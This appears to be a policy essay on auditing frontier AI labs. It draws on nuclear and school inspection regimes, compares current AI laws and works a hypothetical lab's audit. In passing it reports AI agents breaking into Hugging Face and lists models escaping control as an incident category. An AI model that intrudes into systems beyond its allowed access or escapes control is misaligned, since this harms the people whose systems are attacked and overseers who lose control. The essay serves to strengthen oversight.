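GAO recommended that the NRC find a way to spot early signs of decline, such as changes in a company's attitude to safety. The NRC disagreed, arguing that this would involve it in managing the plants, but in 2006 it revised the process to take more account of safety culture. Inspectors now also look for patterns in minor findings. If a plant has 20 findings related to human performance in a year, the NRC records a "theme" in its letter to the company, even if all of them are green.

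More recent changes have relaxed the process. In 2001, two whites in the same area of safety counted as much as one yellow. In January 2026, the commissioners decided that several whites should no longer put a plant in column 3 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They also decided that a white finding shouldn't count against a plant that had found the problem itself, although inspectors still check that the plant has dealt with it.

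There is a good argument for the second change, since a plant's staff will look for fewer problems if they expect the plant to be punished for finding them. The first change is harder to defend because several small failures at one plant may well have a common cause, as three of the four scrams at Watts Bar did.

The NRC also estimates that other changes in 2026 will cut routine inspection hours by 38%. It argues that plants have performed well for years and that some inspections used many resources but found little. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top category and the other five in the second. But Davis-Besse would have been in the top category too. If inspectors find fewer problems after the cut, the public will struggle to tell whether the plants have improved or the inspectors have had less time to look.

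### Why English schools lost their single grade

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to sum up each school as Outstanding, Good, Requires Improvement or Inadequate. In September 2024 the government ended these overall grades for state schools. The Department for Education's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024) said the grades weren't working for parents or schools.

In 2022, Ofsted inspectors rated Caversham Primary School in Reading as Good in every area except leadership, which they rated Inadequate because of failings in how the school kept children safe. That made the school's overall rating Inadequate. Its head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report, and a coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death. Inspectors returned in summer 2023 and rated the school Good.

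Parents also couldn't tell from the single grade "Inadequate" that the teaching was good, or how quickly the school could fix its problems. An average would have been misleading too, because good teaching doesn't make up for failing to protect children. The single grade was also more precise than the judgments behind it, since school inspectors probably face borderline cases just as hospital inspectors do.

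Supporters of the single grade argued that parents need something clear. A parent choosing between five schools can compare five one-word grades in seconds, but may never read five reports. A published grade also makes it harder for a school to play down a bad inspection, and it gave the government a simple rule for when to intervene. The grade doesn't have to be very precise to have these advantages, as long as it identifies the worst schools.

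The government first dropped only the overall grade and kept the separate ones. New report cards followed on 10 November 2025, according to CMS's *Ofsted reforms move ahead* (2025). Inspectors now give each area one of five grades: urgent improvement, needs attention, expected standard, strong standard or exceptional. Tes reports that each grade comes with a written explanation and that there is no overall grade. The reform therefore gave parents both more grades and more explanation.

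Most of the evidence so far is about what people prefer. Ofsted reported that in a YouGov survey before the launch, almost seven in ten parents preferred the new cards to the old reports, while 15% preferred the old ones. This suggests that many parents don't find several grades too complicated. But an independent review of the effect on staff, commissioned by Ofsted, warned that the new system would not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result. Head teachers may now worry about getting a bad grade in several areas instead of a single bad grade overall.

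The survey can't show whether parents choose better schools with the new cards, or whether two teams of inspectors would give the same grades. Moving from four grades to five also adds a boundary for inspectors to disagree about. Ofsted could test how often inspectors agree by sending two teams to each school in a sample at the same time, as the Australian researchers did in nursing homes.

### What AI rules ask labs to provide

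Current rules for frontier labs mostly require written documents, with a few numbers in them. None requires an overall score.

| Rule | What is measurable | What is narrative | Who judges | What follows from a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Levels of model capability; deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents | A safety framework, and a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office; in most cases, outside evaluators also test the model | Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
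| California's SB 53 | Deadlines of 15 days for reporting critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A published framework, a report with each new model, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | The lab assesses its own risks; the state's Attorney General decides whether to sue | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents | A published framework | A new state office oversees labs; the Attorney General can sue | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
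| White House accord | Whether a company has hired an outside auditor by 31 December 2026; other measures depend on standards due by 31 January 2027 | Also depends on those standards | Outside auditors | The commitments are voluntary, so there is no set legal penalty |

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. A lab that signs the code must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable, leave a margin for error, and state what would make its reasoning invalid. It must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but it can give the estimate as a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate". The AI Office will have to work out whether one lab's "moderate" matches another's 5%. The code is voluntary, but a lab that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's requirements and show in some other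 way that it does.

California mainly checks whether a lab is honest and follows its own framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the lab sets danger thresholds, but sets no minimum standard for the thresholds, so a lab could fully comply with a weak framework. It also doesn't require an outside audit, though labs have to say to what extent they used outside evaluators. New York's law originally differed more from California's, but the governor and legislature agreed on amendments that brought the two closer.

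*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, lists six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors under the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are due to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are ready. Until then, each auditor may have to decide what counts as adequate, so the six audits could use different standards. If the companies are also free to choose their own auditors, they will be able to pick lenient ones, as the Nimrod's project team was.

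California's incident rules have no good equivalent of a white rating. The state defines critical safety incidents largely by deaths, injuries or a model escaping control. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a misuse filter probably wouldn't count, because there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone. The NRC sent inspectors to Watts Bar even though none of the scrams there hurt anyone. A regulator that wants early warnings from AI labs should also make them report smaller failures, such as any safeguard that stops working for more than a day.

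### Using an indicator to decide where to inspect

The NRC's experience suggests three rules for indicators that trigger inspections. The trigger should stay active until an inspection has taken place, as it did at Watts Bar. Assessors should compare each lab's indicators with their past values as well as with a fixed limit, because the leak rate at Davis-Besse was well within the limit but far above the plant's normal level. They should also inspect some labs whose indicators all look good, preferably chosen at random.

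AI regulators can't copy the NRC's usual method for setting the first threshold, which is to look for the worst 5% of reactors. That makes sense with 95 reactors, but 5% of nine labs is less than half a lab. For an indicator without past data, such as the share of key staff who take part in emergency drills, NRC and industry experts agreed on a figure. A regulator could do the same for safeguard failures at AI labs and say openly that the number is a judgment.

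Suppose a lab reports how many hours its misuse filters were offline each quarter, and experts agree that more than 20 hours should trigger an inspection. If the total rose from 2 hours to 9, it would still be below the threshold. A second rule, requiring a short inspection whenever the total at least triples, would catch the change. It would also cause false alarms at labs with very low totals, where a rise from one minute to three would trigger an inspection, so the regulator should apply it only when the new total is above a minimum, such as 5 hours.

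Indicators can also be paired, as the NRC does with emergency drills. A plant could get a high success rate by drilling the same team every year. To prevent this, the NRC also tracks the share of key staff who have taken part in a drill in the past two years, and wants at least 80%. An AI lab's success rate in shutdown drills would need the same kind of check, or the lab could keep testing only its best engineers.

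### Letting experts overrule the result

Any set of rules will sometimes give a bad answer, so someone needs the power to override them. The months before the discovery at Davis-Besse show how using that power can go wrong. The NRC had asked plants with similar reactors to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait until spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even this low estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepts. The NRC gave no written reasons for more than a year, and GAO couldn't tell whether the decision had been reasonable.

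The NRC has much better rules for departing from the Action Matrix. A regional office must write down what the matrix requires, what it wants to do instead and why. The agency's top staff official must approve the request, and the NRC then publishes it. A departure can make oversight stricter or more lenient, but it can't move the plant to a different column. Afterwards, staff must consider whether the case shows that the rules need changing.

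Keeping the numeric scores fixed is a particularly good idea for AI assessments. If reviewers think a lab's score is too generous, they should publish their objection beside it instead of changing it. Readers can then see both and later check whether the reviewers' judgment was better than the scoring rule, which they couldn't do if reviewers quietly adjusted the score.

### Putting numbers inside a written verdict

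Ofsted's report cards put a grade and an explanation side by side for each area. An assessor could do the same for an AI lab, with a separate entry for each practice and no overall grade. For example, the assessor might grade monitoring C, report that filters were offline for 9 hours last quarter, and explain that nobody noticed the longest failure until a customer complained. The grade makes it quick to compare labs, the hours can be checked against logs, and the explanation shows the lab what to fix.

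A written verdict should also have room for worries that don't affect any grade. At Davis-Besse, inspectors had reported the acid and rust in 1999, but after the rules changed in 2000, such matters were too minor to include. Each entry could therefore end with the question "What did you see that you can't explain?", which the reviewer must answer even when the grade is an A.

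## Choosing the method for each question: a worked assessment of a lab

An assessor who publishes a grade, a figure and an explanation for each practice still has to decide which to rely on. A figure is enough to establish whether a report came out on time, but when the question is whether anyone at a lab would dare to delay a launch, a figure can at best summarize what the experts found.

Six tests can help with this choice. The word in brackets after a recommendation shows whether it is based on evidence or only on reasoning. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI.

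### Six tests

1. **Can somebody count it?** Use an indicator if two people with the same records would get the same figure. If they would have to interpret what they read, the number is really a rating, and readers need written reasons beside it so that they can dispute it. Questions that are hard to count can still get consistent answers, as when Australian inspectors agreed on which nursing homes were "homelike". (Evidence)

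2. **Does anyone know how the count relates to risk?** If so, an indicator can settle the matter. If not, use it only to choose where experts should look. The 150 indicators that England's hospital regulator combined all looked sensible, but the total didn't predict what inspectors found. (Evidence)

3. **Who controls the data?** An indicator is safest when it comes from records that the lab can't alter, such as the public date of a release. When the lab keeps the records, the assessor needs experts with enough access to compare them with a second source. Asking for a written argument instead of a number doesn't solve the problem, because BAE misled its customer about the Nimrod's safety case just as ambulance staff misreported their response times. (Evidence)

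4. **What would a false pass cost?** A cheap count is enough if the worst result of a mistake is a late document. If the mistake could let a dangerous model out, pay for experts who can find problems that nobody put on a list. (Reasoning)

5. **How many labs must the assessor compare?** A regulator with 300 companies needs indicators, because nobody can read 300 essays or keep dozens of reviewers to one standard. With nine frontier labs, a single team can read everything. (Reasoning)

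6. **How fast does good practice change?** A fixed checklist suits a settled task like filing reports. Where the best methods change every few months, it is better to give experts a lasting goal and let them update the methods, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. (Reasoning)

The last test is easy to misapply because a lab's systems also change quickly, and that kind of change favors automated monitoring over expert assessment. A filter's settings might change several times a week, which only software can keep up with. Brundage and colleagues would therefore monitor such settings automatically, review releases and incidents as they happen, and examine slower-changing things like governance once or twice a year.

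When the tests conflict, the choice of method should usually depend on how much harm a false pass could do. For example, it is easy to count how often a lab's safety committee meets, but if the committee is the only safeguard against releasing a dangerous model, someone should find out what happens at the meetings.

### Five questions for an invented lab

Pellham AI is a hypothetical lab, and all the figures about it are invented. It has released seven models in the past year and has agreed to let an outside team work inside the company for four months.

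| Question | Evidence | Method | Likely gaming | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do required reports appear on time? | Deadlines and publication dates | Count | Calling a new model a minor update, so that no report is due | Keep an independent list of releases |
| How fast does Pellham report serious incidents? | Its incident log and its reports to regulators | Count, with an expert audit of the log | Logging serious incidents as minor, or starting the clock late | Regrade a random sample of minor incidents |
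| Can staff raise concerns safely? | Private interviews, a survey and records of past complaints | Written assessment, with survey figures | Letting managers choose who talks to the reviewers | Pick names at random, including people who have left |
| Are the danger thresholds at the right level? | Pellham's reasons, its test results and cases of real harm | Review of a safety case | Setting a threshold that no model will reach soon | Have experts set their own thresholds first |
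| Can anyone stop a release? | Minutes, messages and the dates of tests | Written assessment, with a required minimum | Giving someone the authority only on paper | Let the reviewers choose which past launches to examine |

**Reports.** Pellham met 38 of its 40 deadlines last year, so it scores 95. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, sets deadlines that suit a count. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also publish any material change to its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. An assistant could check most of this from public dates, but an engineer should judge whether any update Pellham released without a report was a "substantial" modification. (Reasoning) The score does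 not measure the quality of the reports.

**Incidents.** Pellham reported 18 of its 20 serious incidents within 72 hours, which gives it 90. But Pellham decides which incidents are serious, and it logged another 600 as minor. Suppose the reviewers regrade 60 of those at random and find that two were serious. The best estimate is then that the log contains 20 of them, and that Pellham reported only 18 of 40 serious incidents on time, or 45%. This is a rough estimate, since the number of hidden incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 65, but it would justify reading the other 540 entries. Finding none in the sample would be less reassuring than it sounds, because the log could still contain nearly 30. The English ambulance service is a good reason to do this check, as trusts there differed enormously in which calls they put in the most urgent category. (Evidence)

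**Staff concerns.** An outside firm surveyed Pellham's staff, and 85% of those who answered said they could raise a safety concern without harming their careers. Only 60% of staff answered, though. If everyone who didn't answer feels unsafe, the true figure is 51%. The reviewers should also look at the safety team's answers separately, because a company-wide average could hide the fears of twenty people whose warnings matter most. (Reasoning)

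The number of complaints would be a poor indicator here, since a fall could mean fewer problems or more fear of reporting them. Reviewers could instead follow several past complaints from start to finish, which would also show whether anyone acted on them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A survey asking whether staff feel safe raising concerns could miss this kind of failure, because people whose concerns were ignored might still truthfully answer yes.

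Three experts rated Pellham's danger thresholds at 90, 85 and 65, an average of 80. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. That would help outsiders check whether a model has crossed one, but a measurable threshold can still be far too high. The experts should therefore write down where they would put each threshold before they see Pellham's. They can also ask whether a model that could do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have crossed Pellham's cyberattack threshold. If not, the threshold is probably too high.

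An audit under the Illinois law wouldn't answer this question. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit checks whether a developer complies with its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate.

**Stopping a release.** Pellham's framework gives its safety officer the "authority to pause" any launch. The reviewers picked three of the seven launches and read the minutes. The officer had asked for a delay twice, and the chief executive had gone ahead both times, so the reviewers gave Pellham 20.

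They could learn this only from internal records. From public documents and survey answers, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. If the records are thin, an assessor could try a drill. With the board's permission, the assessor would hand the safety officer a realistic but fake test result before a minor launch and see whether the launch stopped. (Reasoning)

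### How a 20 becomes a pass

Pellham's scores are 95, 90, 85, 80 and 20, which average 74. If the pass mark is 70, Pellham passes, although nobody there can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

With these weights and this pass mark, Pellham would pass even if it scored zero on the power to stop a release. The other four scores add up to 350, and 350 ÷ 5 is exactly 70.

Changing the weights helps only if someone picks the right ones. The other four scores average 87.5. If the power to stop a release has a weight of *w* and the others share the rest equally, the total is 87.5 × (1 − *w*) + 20 × *w*. With equal weights, *w* is 20%, and the total falls below 70 only when *w* is more than about 26%. A committee could easily choose a weight on either side of that threshold without realising that it had decided whether Pellham would pass.

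Multiplying the scores instead of adding them is only a little stricter. The fifth root of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.20 is about 0.65, so Pellham would get 65 and fail. But if it scored 30 instead of 20 for the power to stop a release, it would get just over 70 and pass.

The average of 74 is also hard to interpret, because it isn't a percentage of any one thing. Two of the five scores are shares of counted events, one is a share of survey answers, and two are experts' ratings.

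| Rule | Result for Pellham | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An average of at least 70 | Pass, with 74 | Punctual paperwork can make up for a missing safeguard |
| An average of at least 70, and at least 50 on every question | Fail, because of the 20 | A small marking error near 50 can decide the result |
| A written verdict with the scores attached | "Don't rely on Pellham to hold back a dangerous model" | It takes longer to read, and readers must trust the reviewers' judgment |

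A required minimum solves the main problem, and capability maturity models and the NRC's Action Matrix work in a similar way. But setting a minimum for every question would be a mistake. Suppose a good lab has a 5% chance of wrongly falling below the minimum on any one question because of marking errors. If the errors are independent, the lab has a 23% chance of failing at least one of five questions, and a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20.

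The best choice for Pellham is a written verdict with the five scores attached, no total, and a required minimum only for the power to stop a release. This recommendation rests on reasoning, since no study has compared how well the three rules identify unsafe labs, but the arithmetic does show why an average is risky. A regulator that needs an automatic trigger for action can use the minimum by itself.

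### What more access would reveal

Reviewers who couldn't read Pellham's minutes might have given the lab a score of 70 because its safety officer had written authority to pause launches. How much access reviewers have therefore matters as much as whether they use scores or written judgment.

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are a useful guide to this. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) the same month to promote outside audits of frontier labs, as Fortune (2026) reported. The four levels would reveal different things about Pellham:

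| Level | Time and access | What auditors could learn about stopping a release | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Who has the authority on paper | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months; decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Whether practice matched policy in the launches they sampled | $1 million or more |
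| 3. High | Several years; the right to examine any decision, and to follow major ones as they happen | Whether executives overruled the officer in any major launch | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Whether Pellham was hiding models or decisions from its auditors | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January, Brundage and colleagues expected auditors to be ready for level 2 by the middle of 2026. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if people invested heavily.

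The assessment of Pellham needs level 2. Brundage and colleagues say that level 1 auditors can't detect gaps between documents and practice. A level 1 audit is still worthwhile for testing what a model can do. An assessor who has only public documents can count late reports but should write "can't tell" instead of giving a score for the power to stop a release. (Reasoning)

If Pellham withheld the minutes without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do. That is fairer than assuming the worst about an unanswered voluntary survey, because the lab has agreed to an audit and the auditor has asked for a particular record.

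Even with good access, an audit of the main product can miss a riskier model that staff use internally. At Pellham, the reviewers should ask for a list of every model in use before they choose which launches to examine. (Reasoning)

### Paying for it, staffing it and keeping it independent

A deeper audit costs more, but the cost of a false pass can justify it. Take $450,000 for a level 1 audit and $1 million for level 2, a difference of $550,000. Suppose one lab in five has a weakness like Pellham's, and that level 1 misses it 60% of the time and level 2 misses it 20% of the time. Level 2 then prevents a false pass in 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, of audits. It is worth the extra money if a false pass costs more than $550,000 ÷ 0.08, or about $7 million. A late report costs nowhere near that much, while the release of a dangerous model could cost far more. The rates are guesses, but the conclusion would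 survive quite large changes to them. (Reasoning)

Experts may be harder to find than money. An audit of Pellham needs people who understand biological weapons, cyberattacks, model testing and company governance, and few organisations employ them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from elsewhere and take responsibility for the whole report. They would also train academic researchers to help. Meanwhile, assessors can save the experts for the questions that need them. At Pellham, an ordinary auditor could check the reports and most of the incident log, and a weapons specialist would work only on the thresholds. (Reasoning)

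Many of the people best qualified to audit a lab own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees coming from a single client. A firm that audited nine frontier labs for equal fees and did nothing else would get 11% from each, so even a firm with every major lab as a client would exceed the 10% level. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher level.

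A bigger problem is that the lab usually chooses and pays the auditor, much as the Nimrod's project team had its own adviser. A regulator should instead assign the auditor and collect the fee from the lab. (There is evidence that the usual arrangement can fail, but only reasoning to suggest that this one would work better for AI.)

The new rules deal with independence unevenly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real, since a firm could help design Pellham's safeguards and then audit them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the accord sets a date for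 hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit.

Illinois goes further. DLA Piper (2026) calls its law the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement, and says it has provisions on the auditor's independence, experience and access to materials. Latham & Watkins notes that the audits don't become compulsory until January 2028. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee auditing organisations.

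AVERI has interests of its own. It has raised $7.5 million, and its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, says that the institute isn't trying to become an auditor itself, though it does plan some pilot audits. Its levels are useful for describing an audit whoever pays for them, but an organisation other than AVERI should test whether two teams working separately at level 2 reach the same findings. (Reasoning)

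### A model verdict

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A one-page version for Pellham could look like this:

Outsiders can't rely on Pellham AI, a hypothetical lab with invented findings, to hold back a dangerous model, because the chief executive, acting alone, can overrule the safety officer and did so in two of the three launches examined. Pellham should require the board's written approval for any launch that the officer opposes. Three reviewers spent four months at Pellham, with access at assurance level 2. They chose the launches, read the minutes and messages, and privately interviewed 24 current and former staff, but didn't examine models that Pellham uses only internally. In the second launch, the officer asked for nine more days to finish testing for cyberattack ability, and Pellham released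 the model the next morning. Pellham scored 95 for reports on time, 90 for incidents reported within 72 hours, 85 for staff who feel safe raising concerns (60% of staff answered), 80 for danger thresholds, and 20 for power to stop a release, against a required minimum of 50; the scores are not totaled. The reviewers are 90% to 95% confident that the officer could not have stopped either of the two disputed launches. They are only 55% to 75% confident that the danger thresholds are low enough, mainly because Pellham stopped its cyberattack tests while scores were still rising. One reviewer dissented, rating the thresholds 65, and would not rely on the cyberattack threshold at all. Pellham replies that the chief executive had good commercial and technical reasons for both launches, and that neither model has caused serious harm. The reviewers accept that no harm is known, but the tests were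 unfinished when Pellham made the decisions. The finding would improve if Pellham adopted the board rule and followed it in a launch where delay was expensive, and would get worse if the four unexamined launches showed the same pattern. The verdict lapses after six months, or sooner if Pellham replaces the safety officer, changes its release rules or has a serious incident.
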